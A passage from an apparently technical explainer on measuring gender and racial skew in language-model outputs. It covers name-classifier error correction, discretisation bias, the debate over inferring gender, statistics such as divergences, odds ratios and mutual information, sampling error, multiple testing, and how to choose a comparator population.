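If half of a model's characters are women, and the evaluator labels 80% of women and 95% of men correctly, the measured share of women is $0.5 \times 0.80 + 0.5 \times 0.05 = 0.425$, or 42.5%.

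The error in the measured share of women depends on the true share as well as the tool. A tool with the same accuracy would report 72.5% women for a model whose characters are 90% women, but exactly 20% for a model whose characters are 20% women. In the second case, women labelled as men and men labelled as women each make up 4% of all characters, so the errors cancel out. Since several current models make the great majority of their characters female, such a tool would hide a good part of the skew. In the marathon data, where the true share was 50%, Gender API's labels would have given 46.3% women and NamSor's 49.7%. NamSor's figure is close mainly because the number of women it labels as men is nearly the same as the number of men it labels as women.

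If the evaluator knows $s_w$ and $s_m$, solving the equation for $p$ undoes the error:

$$p = \frac{p_{\text{obs}} - (1 - s_m)}{s_w + s_m - 1} = \frac{0.425 - 0.05}{0.75} = 0.50.$$

With more than two groups, a confusion matrix replaces the two accuracy figures. It records how often each true group receives each label.

The correction is only as good as the accuracy figures it uses. Suppose the evaluator takes them from a test on mostly Western names, where the tool labelled 95% of both genders correctly. The corrected share is then $(0.425 - 0.05)/0.90$, or 41.7%, which is further from the truth than the uncorrected 42.5%. Gautam and colleagues argue that error rates from one population don't transfer to another, and that nobody should take a name-based result seriously without self-reported data from the same setting. A language model's characters have their own naming patterns and can't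 report their own gender, but the evaluator can compare the name-based labels with the pronouns in the same texts.

Correcting for a weak classifier's errors makes the estimate noisier, even if the classifier's accuracy is known exactly. The correction divides by $s_w + s_m - 1$, which magnifies random noise by a third in the example, but tenfold if the two accuracies add up to 1.1. If they add up to 1, the labels contain no information and the formula divides by zero. The correction can also produce impossible values. In the example, an observed share of 4% would become −1.3%.

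Wrong labels distort associations more than missed names do, because they mix the groups. If 20% of a model's engineers and 80% of its nurses are women, the tool above would label 20% of the engineers and 65% of the nurses as women, shrinking the gap from 60 points to 45. Pipal and colleagues measured this effect in a sample of real voters, in which 73.3% of Black voters and 20.4% of White voters were registered Democrats. Treating each tool's labels as correct made the gap 36% to 65% too small.

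Dividing by the same 0.75 would restore the 60 points if the tool is equally accurate in both jobs. A language model that reads the whole story may not be, because it can guess from the occupation when the gender is unclear. If it correctly labels 90% of female nurses, 70% of female engineers and 95% of men in both jobs, the observed gap is 55 points. An evaluator who used a single accuracy figure for all women (86%, if the two jobs have equal numbers of people) would correct this to 68 points and overstate the evaluated model's stereotyping.

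### Missing labels

A tool that never assigns a wrong label can still bias the result if it leaves more names unlabelled in one group than in another. Suppose it leaves 40% of women's names and 10% of men's names unlabelled. Out of 100 women and 100 men, it labels 60 women and 90 men, so women appear to make up $60/150$, or 40%. Dividing each count by its group's labelling rate brings both back to 100, and the same correction works for names that the extractor overlooks.

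Researchers often leave some people unlabelled on purpose by keeping only a tool's confident answers. When Sebo and colleagues required 90% confidence from NamSor, wrong answers fell from 4.8% to 1.1% of the labelled runners, but about a fifth of all runners lost their label. Gautam and colleagues object both to this practice and to labelling everyone with the more likely gender. They argue that excluding uninformative names changes who is in the data, and that calling every Miaoran a woman because a tool gives the name a 60% chance of being female builds in a systematic error.

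Language models also abstain more often for some groups than for others. In the study by Pipal and colleagues, Claude Haiku 4.5 labelled only about half of the North Carolina voters. It gave no usable label to 75% of the Black voters, 67.5% of the White, 29.4% of the Asian and 18.2% of the Hispanic ones. The sample was 25% Black by design, but Haiku's labels implied 9.7%. Even if every label it gave had been correct, the missing labels would have lowered the figure to 14% or less.

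Abstaining also makes a tool look more accurate than it is. Haiku was right on 89.3% of the voters it labelled, while pyethnicity was right on 78.5% of all voters. On the voters whom both tools labelled, pyethnicity scored 90.0%, so Haiku's lead came entirely from skipping names that were hard to classify. Small changes in the request also greatly affect how many people Haiku labels. When Pipal and colleagues asked for "ethnic or cultural background" instead of race, it labelled 1% of a test sample.

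Dividing by each group's labelling rate corrects the group totals but not errors that vary within a group. Haiku's labels added six years to the age gap between White and Black voters, and 4.4 of those years came from which voters it left out, possibly because older Black voters less often have distinctive first names. A single confusion matrix cannot correct this error. A similar problem would arise in fiction if a tool recognised Black characters only by distinctive first names, and the model gave such names to athletes more often than to lawyers. The labelled characters would then misrepresent which jobs Black characters hold, even after the evaluator reweighted the totals.

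Pipal and colleagues tried using pyethnicity's labels where Haiku gave none. This nearly eliminated the error in the estimated age gap, but it made the estimate of the party registration gap less accurate than using Haiku's labels alone, because the added labels contained more mistakes.

### Forcing probabilities into single labels

Most name classifiers return a probability for each group, and researchers then label the name with the most likely one. This introduces discretisation bias, even when the probabilities are correct. If a model writes 100 characters whose names each have a 60% chance of belonging to a woman, the expected number of women is 60, but this method labels all 100 as women. If it writes 1,000 characters whose surnames each have a 30% chance of belonging to a Black person and a 70% chance of belonging to a White person, the expected number of Black characters is 300, but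 the method labels none as Black.

Dong, Schein and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing Discretization-Induced Bias in Demographic Prediction*, found this error in a commercial file of American voters that many campaigns and academics use. In North Carolina, there were 28.2% fewer voters labelled Black in the file than had reported being Black. Errors in the probabilities accounted for 16.3 percentage points of this, and converting the probabilities to labels accounted for the other 11.9. In 48 of 50 states, the labels gave a lower share of voters of colour than the file's own probabilities implied. Keeping only labels with at least 80% confidence, the usual precaution, dropped about a third of the North Carolina voters and increased the undercount.

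They also proved how large the bias can get for a calibrated classifier. Such a classifier's probabilities are right on average, so among people it gives a 60% chance of being women, 60% are women. If the names contain no information, every person receives the label of the largest group. If the classifier is perfect, there is no bias. In between, the bias towards any group is at most the average probability that the classifier gives to wrong answers. Better classifiers therefore help, but they don't guarantee an unbiased count unless they are perfect.

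An evaluator who only wants a group's share can skip the labels and average the probabilities. With $q_i$ as the probability that character $i$ is a woman, the estimate for $n$ characters is

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} q_i .$$

If the analysis needs a label for each person, Dong and colleagues recommend choosing all the labels together so that each group's total matches the sum of its probabilities. On the North Carolina voters, this lowered accuracy only slightly, from 84.4% to 84.1%, and halved the total deviation from the true shares. Drawing each person's label at random according to their probabilities also gets the totals right on average, but only 77.6% of the labels were correct.

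Researchers can also balance classification errors so that they cancel out. *Impact of gender on the formation and outcome of formal mentoring relationships* (2022) adjusted its cut-offs slightly to balance the expected errors for men and women. This helps when estimating the overall share of each gender, but each group still includes some misclassified people.

Using probabilities instead of single labels does not correct estimates of associations. When Pipal and colleagues used probabilities as weights, their estimates understated the registration gap by 58% to 81%, more than single labels did. BIRDiE, a statistical method that estimates race and the outcome jointly, came within 0.012 of the true gap of 0.529. It assumes that the outcome is unrelated to the name once race and location are known. That seems plausible for voters, but less so for fiction, where the same model generates the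 name and the job together and may well use some names more often for surgeons, even among characters of the same race.

Gender probabilities that are calibrated for real people may also be wrong for fictional characters. A name database might correctly report that 60% of real people called Miaoran are women, while a model uses the name only for women. Averaging the database's probabilities would then underestimate the share of women among the model's characters with that name.

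### The dispute over inferring gender

Many researchers, notably transgender scholars, object to assigning these labels at all, not only to the statistical problems that wrong labels cause. Gautam and colleagues argue that inferring gender from names often misgenders trans people and leaves out non-binary people, which damages their dignity. The harm continues when the labels circulate, and datasets with binary gender labels for named language researchers remain in use years after their publication. The errors mostly affect people whom the data already represent poorly. Gautam and colleagues consider it unacceptable to present results about real people based solely on inferences from their names, even when the purpose is fairness, and they remind researchers that they can decline to do the study.

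Dong and Wang (2026), in *Algorithmic Gender Prediction Is Illegitimate, But Gender Imputation Can Yield Valid Measurements*, accept nearly all of this but separate the legitimacy of a gender prediction from the validity of a measurement that uses it. (Dong also led the work on voter labels.) They call a prediction illegitimate if it restricts people's ability to determine their own gender, and they think every gender prediction does so to some degree. A measurement is valid if it measures what it should. They argue that imputation, their term for predictions that serve to describe or audit a system in the aggregate, can give a valid measure of a disparity between groups.

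Dong and Wang mainly argue that discrimination often depends on perceived gender. A recruiter who reads an application from a woman called Alex may assume she is a man, and in a study of how recruiters treat applications, that assumption is the relevant variable. Street harassers also act on the gender they perceive. Dong and Wang conclude that imputed gender can help detect prejudice against women and femininity, but that it mostly can't detect prejudice against people who depart from gender norms and tends to reinforce it.

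Dong and colleagues also worry about the consequences of rejecting imputation altogether. In 2013 the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau used imputed race to detect discrimination in car loans, and opponents attacked the statistics to weaken the regulator. But the example also shows a risk of imputation, because Dong and colleagues cite two studies, one of them by those opponents, in which inaccurate race models overstated disparities. Dong and Wang therefore say that researchers should impute gender only if they have no reasonable alternative and the benefit is real. They also say that researchers should define narrowly which aspect of gender they mean (for example, gender as a recruiter perceives it from a written name), report only aggregates, and use probabilities instead of single labels.

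The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Gautam and colleagues accept research on how people perceive names, and find it "marginally acceptable" to draw conclusions about gender bias from imaginary people. Dong and Wang agree that a generated person can't suffer from misgendering, and add that such a person has only an appearance, with no gender identity to get wrong. The papers mainly disagree about results for real people without self-reports. Gautam and colleagues consider these results worthless as well as harmful, while Dong and Wang think comparisons with other evidence can sometimes show that they are valid.

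The people in most bias probes are invented, so the strongest ethical objection has little force there. It applies fully when a model lists real physicists or politicians, but an evaluator can usually consult a biography for well-known people, as Dong and Wang themselves suggest for actors in films.

In fiction, the remaining objection to name classifiers is that their categories are too limited. Ordinary classifiers offer only two genders, so a probe that relies on them reports zero non-binary characters even for a model that writes hundreds. Counting pronouns is crude, but it can detect some of these characters.

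## Statistics for skew and association

Once every character has a label, the evaluator has a table of counts and needs a few numbers that describe it. Suppose a model writes 100 engineers and 100 nurses:

| | Women | Men | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| Nurses | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Both | 110 | 90 | 200 |

Women make up 55% of the 200 people, close to an even split. But four in five engineers are men and nine in ten nurses are women, and no statistic that uses only the bottom row can detect this.

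### Measures of skew

The simplest measure is the percentage-point gap, a group's share of the outputs minus its share in the comparator. Against an even split, the gap for women is −30 points among the engineers, +40 among the nurses and +5 overall. The gap is easy to understand and, unlike most other measures, shows the direction of the skew. However, gaps with opposite signs cancel out in an average, and an attribute with several groups has a separate gap for each.

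Total variation distance combines the gaps into one number. If $p(g)$ is the share of group $g$ in the outputs and $q(g)$ its share in the comparator,

$$\mathrm{TVD}(p,q)=\tfrac12\sum_g |p(g)-q(g)|.$$

Total variation distance is the smallest share of the outputs whose group would have to change for the two distributions to match. With two groups, it equals the absolute difference between either group's share of the outputs and its share of the comparator. With more groups, it doesn't show which are underrepresented, and it treats a five-point shortfall the same whether the group is small or large. If the model never writes about a group that makes up 5% of the comparator, the distance is 0.05, the same as when women make up 55% of the outputs and half of the comparator.

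Jensen–Shannon divergence gives more weight to such erasure. It compares both distributions with their average, $m(g)=\tfrac12[p(g)+q(g)]$:

$$\mathrm{JSD}(p,q)=\tfrac12\sum_g p(g)\log_2\frac{p(g)}{m(g)}+\tfrac12\sum_g q(g)\log_2\frac{q(g)}{m(g)}.$$

The divergence is 0.0018 for 55% women against an even split. It is 0.025, or 14 times as much, for a model that drops a 5% minority and gives its share to the majority. But the values are hard to interpret. Few readers would guess that a divergence of 0.147 corresponds to a 40-point gap among the nurses.

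The divergence is also not a true distance, because the divergence between two distributions can exceed the sum of their divergences from a third. Its square root is a true distance, and *Who Should Be Generated?* uses this to bound the effect of the choice of comparator. If scores are square roots, switching comparators can change a model's score by at most the distance between the two comparators. For example, replacing a comparator of 33% women with an even split can change the score by at most 0.15.

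Some researchers use the older Kullback–Leibler divergence, $\sum_g p(g)\log[p(g)/q(g)]$. *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses it to compare the groups in fairness datasets with a population. It has no upper limit, and becomes infinite if the outputs include a group that is absent from the comparator. Its estimates can also be very unstable. *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* (2026), an audit of image generators, compares the ages of generated faces with those of the world population. For the model Flux, the Kullback–Leibler divergence was 0.86 (95% confidence interval 0.70 to 4.44), while the Jensen–Shannon divergence for the same faces was 0.12 (0.11 to 0.13).

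All these divergences assume that each person belongs to exactly one group. The US labour figures break this assumption for race because they count a worker who is both White and Hispanic in both groups, so the shares for cooks add up to about 133%. In the engineer audit, van der Linden and colleagues found that fewer than 1% of the generated profiles had more than one racial label. A model that reproduced the workforce perfectly, but labelled every Hispanic worker only as Hispanic, would therefore seem to generate too few White workers. This may explain part of the 31-point shortfall of White workers in that audit.

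Entropy and the share of the commonest group measure how concentrated the outputs are, without any comparator. Entropy is

$$H=-\sum_g p(g)\log_2 p(g).$$

It is 0 if everyone belongs to one group, and reaches its maximum when all groups are equally common (1 bit for two groups, 2 bits for four). Here are all the measures for the example, with an even split as the comparator where one is needed:

| | Engineers | Nurses | Both |
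|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage-point gap for women | −30 | +40 | +5 |
| Total variation distance | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | 0.073 | 0.147 | 0.002 |
| Entropy (bits) | 0.72 | 0.47 | 0.99 |
| Share of the commonest group | 80% | 90% | 55% |

Neither measure of concentration depends on which group is most common, so 80 female engineers would have the same entropy as 80 male ones. A model can therefore match the entropy of a workforce and still get its composition wrong. Gemini's average racial entropy was 1.26 bits, close to the 1.32 in the labour figures, but van der Linden and colleagues estimated by regression that its share of White workers was 44 points too low in a typical occupation.

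### Measures of association

The odds that an engineer is a woman are 20 to 80, or 0.25. For a nurse, they are 90 to 10, or 9. The odds ratio divides one by the other:

$$\mathrm{OR}=\frac{20/80}{90/10}=\frac{1}{36}.$$

An odds ratio of 1 means no association. Swapping the two jobs would give 36, so researchers often take the logarithm, which makes the two results equal in size and opposite in sign. Log-odds are also commonly used to compare the words that describe different groups. Odds ratios are easy to misread as ratios of shares. Women's share is 4.5 times as high among the nurses as among the engineers, not 36 times.

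The odds ratio can also be uninformative when a cell of the table is empty. If all 100 nurses were women, the ratio would be zero whether women made up 1% or 60% of the engineers. Empty cells are common. In the engineer audit, two of the four models gave every profile in the typical occupation the same gender. The usual remedy is to add 0.5 to each cell, but the result then depends mainly on the sample size. With 20% women among the engineers and no male nurses, the adjusted ratio would be about 1/790 for 100 profiles per job and 1/8,000 for 1,000.

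The chi-square statistic compares the observed counts $O$ with the counts $E$ that we would expect if job and gender were unrelated. Since 55% of all the people are women, we would expect 55 women and 45 men in each job, and every cell is off by 35:

$$\chi^2=\sum\frac{(O-E)^2}{E}=2\cdot\frac{35^2}{55}+2\cdot\frac{35^2}{45}\approx 99.0.$$

In a table with two rows and two columns, chance alone produces a value above 3.84 only 5% of the time, so the evidence for an association is overwhelming. But chi-square measures the strength of the evidence, not of the association. Ten times as many profiles with the same shares would give 990. Dividing by the number of people $n$ removes this effect and gives phi:

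$$|\varphi|=\sqrt{\chi^2/n}=\sqrt{99.0/200}\approx 0.70.$$

Phi is 0 when job and gender are unrelated and 1 when each perfectly predicts the other. For a table with $r$ rows and $c$ columns, Cramér's V does the same job:

$$V=\sqrt{\frac{\chi^2}{n\,\min(r-1,\,c-1)}}.$$

Unlike the odds ratio, phi depends on how many people of each occupation the evaluator generates. If there were 1,000 engineers instead of 100, and 200 of the 1,000 were women, the odds ratio would still be 1/36, but phi would fall to 0.46. Phi also can't always reach 1. With 110 women, 90 men and 100 people in each job, the most segregated table possible has a phi of 0.90.

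Mutual information measures how much the job reveals about gender:

$$I(G;R)=\sum_{g,r}P(g,r)\log_2\frac{P(g,r)}{P(g)\,P(r)}.$$

In the example, mutual information is 0.40 bits. The entropy of gender is 0.99 bits for all 200 people but averages 0.60 within a job. Because the two jobs have equal numbers of people, 0.40 is also the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the engineers' gender shares and the nurses'. Mutual information works for any number of groups and jobs, but it doesn't show which group is associated with which job. A model that made 80% of engineers and 10% of nurses women would get the same 0.40. The logarithm for a single pair, called pointwise mutual information, does show the direction. It is −1.46 for women and engineering and +0.71 for women and nursing.

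Zhang and colleagues apply both formulas to words that occur near each other, which can hide an association. Their example is WinoBias, a set of test sentences such as one where a physician hires a secretary because "he" or "she" was overwhelmed with clients. Each job appears equally often with male and female pronouns, so the pointwise mutual information is zero for every pair, even though in half of the sentences the pronoun refers to someone in a job stereotypical for that gender. The same could happen in generated fiction. If 100 stories each featured a male engineer and a female nurse, with equal numbers of male and female pronouns, "engineer" would appear equally often with "he" and "she". Counting characters instead of words would show that job and gender are perfectly associated in these stories.

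### The two HELM counts

*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022) introduced HELM, a benchmark that includes two such word-counting measures. One, demographic representation, uses a list of words for each group, such as "she" and "daughter" for women. The evaluator counts how often each list's words occur across all outputs, converts the counts into shares, and computes the total variation distance between these shares and equal shares.

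Stereotypical association repeats this calculation for a term $t$, such as "mathematician", using only the outputs that contain the term. The final score is the average over a set of terms $T$:

$$\text{stereotypical association}=\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t\in T}\mathrm{TVD}(P^{t},\,\text{uniform}),$$

where $P^t$ gives each group's share of the counted words in outputs that contain $t$. With $k$ groups, both measures range from 0 to $(k-1)/k$, so the maximum is 0.5 for two genders and 0.67 for three racial groups. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* illustrates them with four short outputs that contain five male words and two female ones, giving a representation score of $|5/7-0.5|=0.214$. The three outputs about a mathematician contain three male words and one female, for an association score of 0.25.

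If each profile in the engineer and nurse table contained one gendered word, demographic representation would be 0.05. Stereotypical association would be 0.30 for engineers and 0.40 for nurses, or 0.35 on average, so it detects skew that the overall share hides. However, its name is misleading, because it measures the average skew within each topic. If a model made 80% of its engineers and 80% of its nurses women, the score would still be 0.30, even though job and gender would be unrelated and phi would be zero. A model that reversed the stereotypes, with 80% women among engineers and 10% among nurses, would score 0.35, the same as the original.

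Both measures also count words instead of people. "Holistic Evaluation of Language Models" (HELM) warns that such counts are brittle, partly because writers specify the demographic group of some people and not others. For example, someone may write "male nurse" for a man but "nurse" for a woman.

The results also depend on the word lists. HELM identifies race by surname and has lists for White, Hispanic and Asian people but none for Black people. Its White list includes Jackson and Williams, which are also the surnames of many Black Americans. In its list of female words, "femen" appears where the male list has "males", and is apparently a typo for "females". *FairLangProc* (Pérez-Peralta, Benítez-Peña and Lillo, 2025) presents a software package that calculates the same counts and lets users compare them with distributions other than equal shares. The short female word list in its demonstration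 omits "aunt", so a sentence about an aunt who is baking counts as mentioning no woman.

### Separating a shift from exaggeration

When a probe covers many occupations, a regression can show whether the deviations from the comparator follow a pattern. The audit of 41 occupations by van der Linden and colleagues uses this method, which earlier audits had applied to image search. In its simplest form,

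$$p_o=\tilde x+a+b\,(x_o-\tilde x),$$

where $p_o$ is women's share of the outputs for occupation $o$, $x_o$ is their share in the reference data and $\tilde x$ is a typical reference share. The intercept $a$ is a uniform shift, the number of points by which the model raises or lowers women's share everywhere. The slope $b$ shows what happens to the differences between occupations. A slope of 1 preserves them, a higher slope exaggerates them and a lower one shrinks them.

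Suppose women make up 15% of real engineers and 85% of real nurses. The model's 20% and 90% are each five points too high, so the shift is +5 and the slope is 1. Now suppose the real shares are 30% and 80%. The model widens the gap from 50 points to 70, so the slope is 1.4, and the shift at the 55% midpoint is zero. The same outputs, with a phi of 0.70, can therefore come from a model that exaggerates the workforce's segregation or from one that only reproduces it.

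The regression should be centred on a typical occupation. In the second case, the uncentred line would be $p_o=1.4x_o-22$ (in percentage points). The intercept of −22 is the line's value for an imaginary occupation with no women, so it should not be read as a severe lack of women overall.

A straight line can also predict shares below 0% or above 100%, so van der Linden and colleagues fit a logistic curve:

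$$\ln\frac{p_o}{1-p_o}=\alpha+\beta\,(x_o-\tilde x).$$

They set $\tilde x$ to the median occupation's share, about 36% for women. For GPT-4, $\alpha$ was −0.13, which corresponds to 46.7% women, so the shift was about +10.7 points. The raw coefficients are easy to misinterpret because an $\alpha$ of zero means 50% women rather than agreement with the labour figures, and a model that matched those figures exactly would have a $\beta$ of at least 4, not 1. They therefore convert $\beta$ to a scale on which 1 means agreement.

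Even so, one number can't describe a curve whose slope changes. GPT-4's curve rises by about 3.7 points for each point of real share near the median and flattens toward 0% and 100%. Its converted slope is only 1.17, presumably because the conversion covers the whole range.

### Small samples distort the measures

Distances can't be negative, so random variation pushes them up even when a model is unbiased. Suppose a model gives each character a gender by a fair coin toss, and the evaluator compares women's share with 50%. With a single name, the share is either 0% or 100%, so the distance is always 0.50. The expected distance is about 0.12 with ten names and 0.04 with a hundred, or roughly $0.4/\sqrt n$ with $n$ names. A model tested on ten names will tend to look more biased than the same model tested on a hundred. The signed gap doesn't have this problem, because positive and negative errors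 cancel on average.

Cramér's V has the same upward bias, which can be large in a big table. If a model used the same mix of four racial groups in all 41 occupations, V should be zero, but with ten profiles per occupation it would come out at about 0.31.

Entropy errs in the other direction. *Exposing Diversity Bias in Deep Generative Models* (Farnia, Jalali and Ospanov, 2026) restates a result from the 1950s that the entropy of a sample is too low by about $(r-1)/2n$ on average, where $r$ is the number of categories and $n$ the sample size. The formula is in nats, the unit for natural logarithms (one nat is 1.44 bits). For four groups and 30 outputs, the shortfall is a tolerable 0.05 nats, or 0.07 bits. It is much larger for first names or nationalities, where there may be more categories than outputs. The shortfall would then make a model look less varied than it is.

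Simulation is a simple way to check for these errors. The evaluator draws many samples of the same size as the real one from the comparator and calculates the statistic for each, which shows what values an unbiased model would produce. *Who Should Be Generated?* generated 30 texts for each combination of job, country, format and prompt type, and left out any combination where fewer than 20 of a model's texts had a usable label. If the models had matched the target exactly, their average Jensen–Shannon divergence would almost never have exceeded 0.033. The observed averages were between 0.508 and 0.606, so small samples explain very little of the divergence.

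### Confidence intervals and repeated outputs

The usual 95% confidence interval for a share is $\hat p\pm1.96\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$. For 55% women among 200 people, it runs from 48% to 62%, which includes an even split. This formula treats the number of nurses as random, but the evaluator fixed it at 100. Calculating the standard error within each job and combining the two gives an interval of 50.1% to 59.9%, which just excludes an even split. The association is clear either way, because the interval for the odds ratio runs from about 1/81 to 1/16, entirely below 1.

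The usual formula for the margin of error fails when a group is missing from the sample. If none of 100 engineers is a woman, the formula gives a margin of zero. But a model that made 3% of its engineers women would produce such a sample about one time in twenty, so the evaluator can't rule out a share of up to about 3%.

For more complicated statistics, researchers often use the bootstrap. They draw new samples from their data, with replacement, and measure how much the statistic varies across them. *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* computes its intervals this way. For a distance, however, an interval that excludes zero is not evidence of skew, because nearly all the resampled distances are above zero even for an unbiased model.

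All these intervals assume that the outputs are independent. If the evaluator requests characters in lists of ten, those in the same list may resemble each other. With $m$ characters per list and a correlation of $\rho$ between them, $n$ characters are worth only

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. For 200 characters in lists of ten with a correlation of 0.5, this is 36, and the interval for 55% women widens to 39–71%. The correlation can also be negative, for example if the model alternates between men and women, and the true interval is then narrower than the usual one. In either case, the evaluator can bootstrap whole lists or stories instead of single characters.

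Even if every request goes out in a fresh context, 10,000 profiles of engineers are data on only one occupation. This matters a lot in the regressions by van der Linden and colleagues, who estimated GPT-4's intercept for women in several ways and got nearly the same value each time but very different standard errors. The ordinary regression had a standard error of 0.226, which puts the shift between about 0 and +22 points. The robust regression, which gives less weight to outlying occupations and supplies their main results, had a standard error of 0.006, which puts the shift between +10 and +11 points.

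The smaller figure seems to come from treating GPT-4's 410,000 profiles as independent observations. DeepSeek had a tenth as many profiles, and its robust standard error was about four times as large. The narrow interval is reasonable for a claim about these 41 occupations and this prompt, but a claim about occupations in general requires the wide interval, under which GPT-4's shift is only borderline.

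### Many tests at once

Comparing four models across 41 occupations and five groups (women and four racial groups) takes 820 tests. Even if every model matched the comparator, about 41 of these would be significant at the 5% level. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which lowers it here to 0.00006. This correction makes even one false positive unlikely, but it misses many real differences.

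Controlling the false discovery rate is less strict. The evaluator sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is no larger than $0.05\,k/m$, where $k$ is its position in the list, and counts it and all those before it as significant. On average, no more than 5% of the significant results should be false, at least if the tests are independent. Van der Linden and colleagues used this correction for their regressions. *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* made no correction and found that 23 of 24 combinations of model and attribute differed significantly from the world population. Chance alone would produce only about one such result, so a correction might remove a borderline result but could hardly change the conclusion.

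Correcting for multiple tests doesn't show whether a difference is large enough to matter. In the 41-occupation audit, the −0.5-point shift in DeepSeek's share of Hispanic workers was significant at the 0.1% level, but the audit sensibly classed it as approximately zero. A correction also can't account for unreported tests. An evaluator who tries five prompts and four statistics, then publishes only the most striking result, has in effect run 20 tests.

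### When pooling reverses a result

Suppose a second model also writes 200 characters but chooses their jobs itself. It writes 160 engineers, of whom 40 are women (25%), and 40 nurses, of whom 38 are women (95%). In both jobs, its share of women is five percentage points higher than the first model's. But its overall share is lower, at 39% (78 of 200) compared with 55%, because it writes so many engineers. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox.

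The pooled figure is the relevant one for estimating how often readers will encounter women. To compare how the models treat a given job, the evaluator should look at each job separately or give both models the same mix of jobs. With equal numbers of engineers and nurses, 60% of the people the second model names would be women.

A similar reversal appears in the regressions by van der Linden and colleagues. Women's shift was +10.7 points for GPT-4, +9.1 for DeepSeek and +6.9 for Mistral, but −7.6 for Gemini. The simple average is +4.8 points, yet the regression on all four models together gave −6.1 points. That pooled estimate comes from a new curve fitted to all the data, whose intercept (−0.85) happened to be close to Gemini's (−0.93). A reader who saw only the pooled result would conclude that language models write too few women in a typical occupation, although three of the four models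 wrote a larger share of women than in the labour figures.

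## Choosing the population to compare with

Every measure of skew needs a distribution to compare with, and the formulas work with any the evaluator picks. In *Who Should Be Generated?*, six models each invented a US chief executive 30 times, and between 77% and 100% of each model's characters were women. An evaluator could compare those results with women's share of actual chief-executive jobs (33.0%), their share of US residents (49.8%), or an equal split between the two genders (50.0%).

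All six models name a larger share of women than any of the three comparators would predict. A model that chose gender by coin toss would produce 77% women or more in a set of 30 only about three times in a thousand, so even the least skewed model, at 77%, almost certainly favours women. The size of the excess depends on the comparator. For that model, it is 44 points against office-holders and 27 against residents. None of the comparators can show whether the excess is a fault, and some readers would call it a distortion while others would welcome it.

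Anyone can measure the composition of repeated outputs, but nothing in the prompt, the outputs or the population data determines what that composition should be. The paper calls this the missing-target problem. A comparison distribution becomes a target only when an evaluator adopts it as the standard and gives reasons. Without those reasons, the evaluator can report that the outputs differ from the distribution, but not that they fall short of a standard.

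Established definitions of fairness don't supply the missing figure either. The paper reviews 13 of them. Equalised odds, for example, requires a system to make errors equally often for each group, which is meaningless for invented people, who have no true gender. Demographic parity requires equal rates of favourable decisions for groups of existing people, such as loan applicants, but doesn't determine how large each group should be.

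### The case for each comparator

The best argument for current office-holders is realism. Someone who generates 500 chief executives for a business simulation presumably wants them to resemble actual ones. Stories in which half of all chief executives are women could also make readers think that the job is more equal than it is. (The 2015 image-search experiment found that search results had a small effect on people's estimates of this kind, so the worry has some support.)

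Some researchers treat labour figures as the correct answer. *Unboxing Occupational Bias* (Gorti, Chadha and Gaur, 2024) compared the outputs of seven models with US labour data, then used examples from the same data to reduce the models' bias scores. By this standard, a model would be about right if two thirds of its chief executives were men. Van der Linden and colleagues also used labour figures in their audit, but only as a descriptive baseline, because the figures reflect historical inequities.

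A country's residents are the natural comparison for anyone who thinks that stories set there should reflect the people who live there. Each group's share of residents doesn't depend on who managed to enter a particular profession, but using these shares sets the same target for chief executives and nurses.

Giving every category an equal share requires no population data, so it works even for imaginary countries. It also means that a model matching the target would name small groups as often as large ones. If a model matched resident shares instead, a group that makes up 1% of the population would be missing from a set of 30 stories about three times in four ($0.99^{30}\approx0.74$). Equal and resident shares are almost the same for gender, but they can be far apart for race. *Who Should Be Generated?* uses US census figures with eight categories, so each would get 12.5%. Pacific Islanders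 are 0.19% of the population and non-Hispanic White people are 57.8%, so equal shares would give each Pacific Islander about 300 times the weight of each non-Hispanic White person.

The shares that the equal-category rule assigns also depend on how finely a census divides people. Asian Americans form one category, so they would get 12.5% of American characters. The Canadian census has 13 categories, and six of them (South Asian, Chinese, Filipino, Southeast Asian, Korean and Japanese) cover roughly the same groups. The rule would give these six categories 46% of Canadian characters, although they make up 16% of Canadians.

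The most direct way to test whether a model repeats stereotypes is to compare its answers with a survey of those stereotypes. In *Gender bias and stereotypes in Large Language Models*, Kotek, Dockum and Sun (2023) gave four models ambiguous sentences such as "the doctor phoned the nurse because she was late" and asked who was late. They varied the pronoun and the order of the two jobs in 15 such sentences, and asked each of the 60 resulting questions three times. The models mostly matched "she" with the stereotypically female job and "he" with the stereotypically male one.

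Kotek and colleagues then compared how often the models chose each job with two rankings of the same jobs, one from people's ratings of how male or female a job seems and one from US labour statistics. For "he", the correlation (Kendall's tau) was 0.67 with the ratings and 0.50 with the statistics. Ignoring ties, the models put two randomly chosen jobs in the same order as the ratings about 84% of the time, and in the same order as the statistics 75% of the time. For "she", the correlations were nearly equal, at 0.49 and 0.46. The researchers had picked the jobs using ratings of this kind, which may have favoured the ratings. The finding is now mainly of historical interest, because models that make at least 77% of American chief executives women match neither the stereotype nor the statistics.

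Training text would be the best comparator for finding the source of a skew. If women were 30% of the chief executives in a model's training text but 90% of those in its stories, the model would not simply be copying that text. Companies rarely disclose their training text, so researchers need a substitute, such as the contemporary fiction from which Lucy and Bamman took their prompts for GPT-3. Training text is much less suitable as a target for what a model should produce. *Who Should Be Generated?* points out that a census and a record of media portrayals can describe the same population, but that using the portrayals as the standard would commit the evaluator to repeating past choices about whom to portray.

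An evaluator can also report results without choosing a target. For example, they can report that all 30 chief executives were women, or that gender depends strongly on occupation. Such results can show how two versions of a model differ or that a group never appears, but not which version is better. An evaluator who then rewards the model with the higher entropy has in effect chosen equal shares as the target, because entropy is highest when all categories are equally common.

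### Four decisions before a comparator becomes a target

*Who Should Be Generated?* asks evaluators to make four commitments, in a fixed order.

The paper first identifies what the outputs distribute and why anyone is assessing it. For the chief executives, it concludes that repeated stories distribute the possibility of being shown in that role in present-day America. Each story adds one main character to the count. The prompts are not requests for a workforce simulation, a historical reconstruction or a story for a particular audience, which would be different uses and might need different targets.

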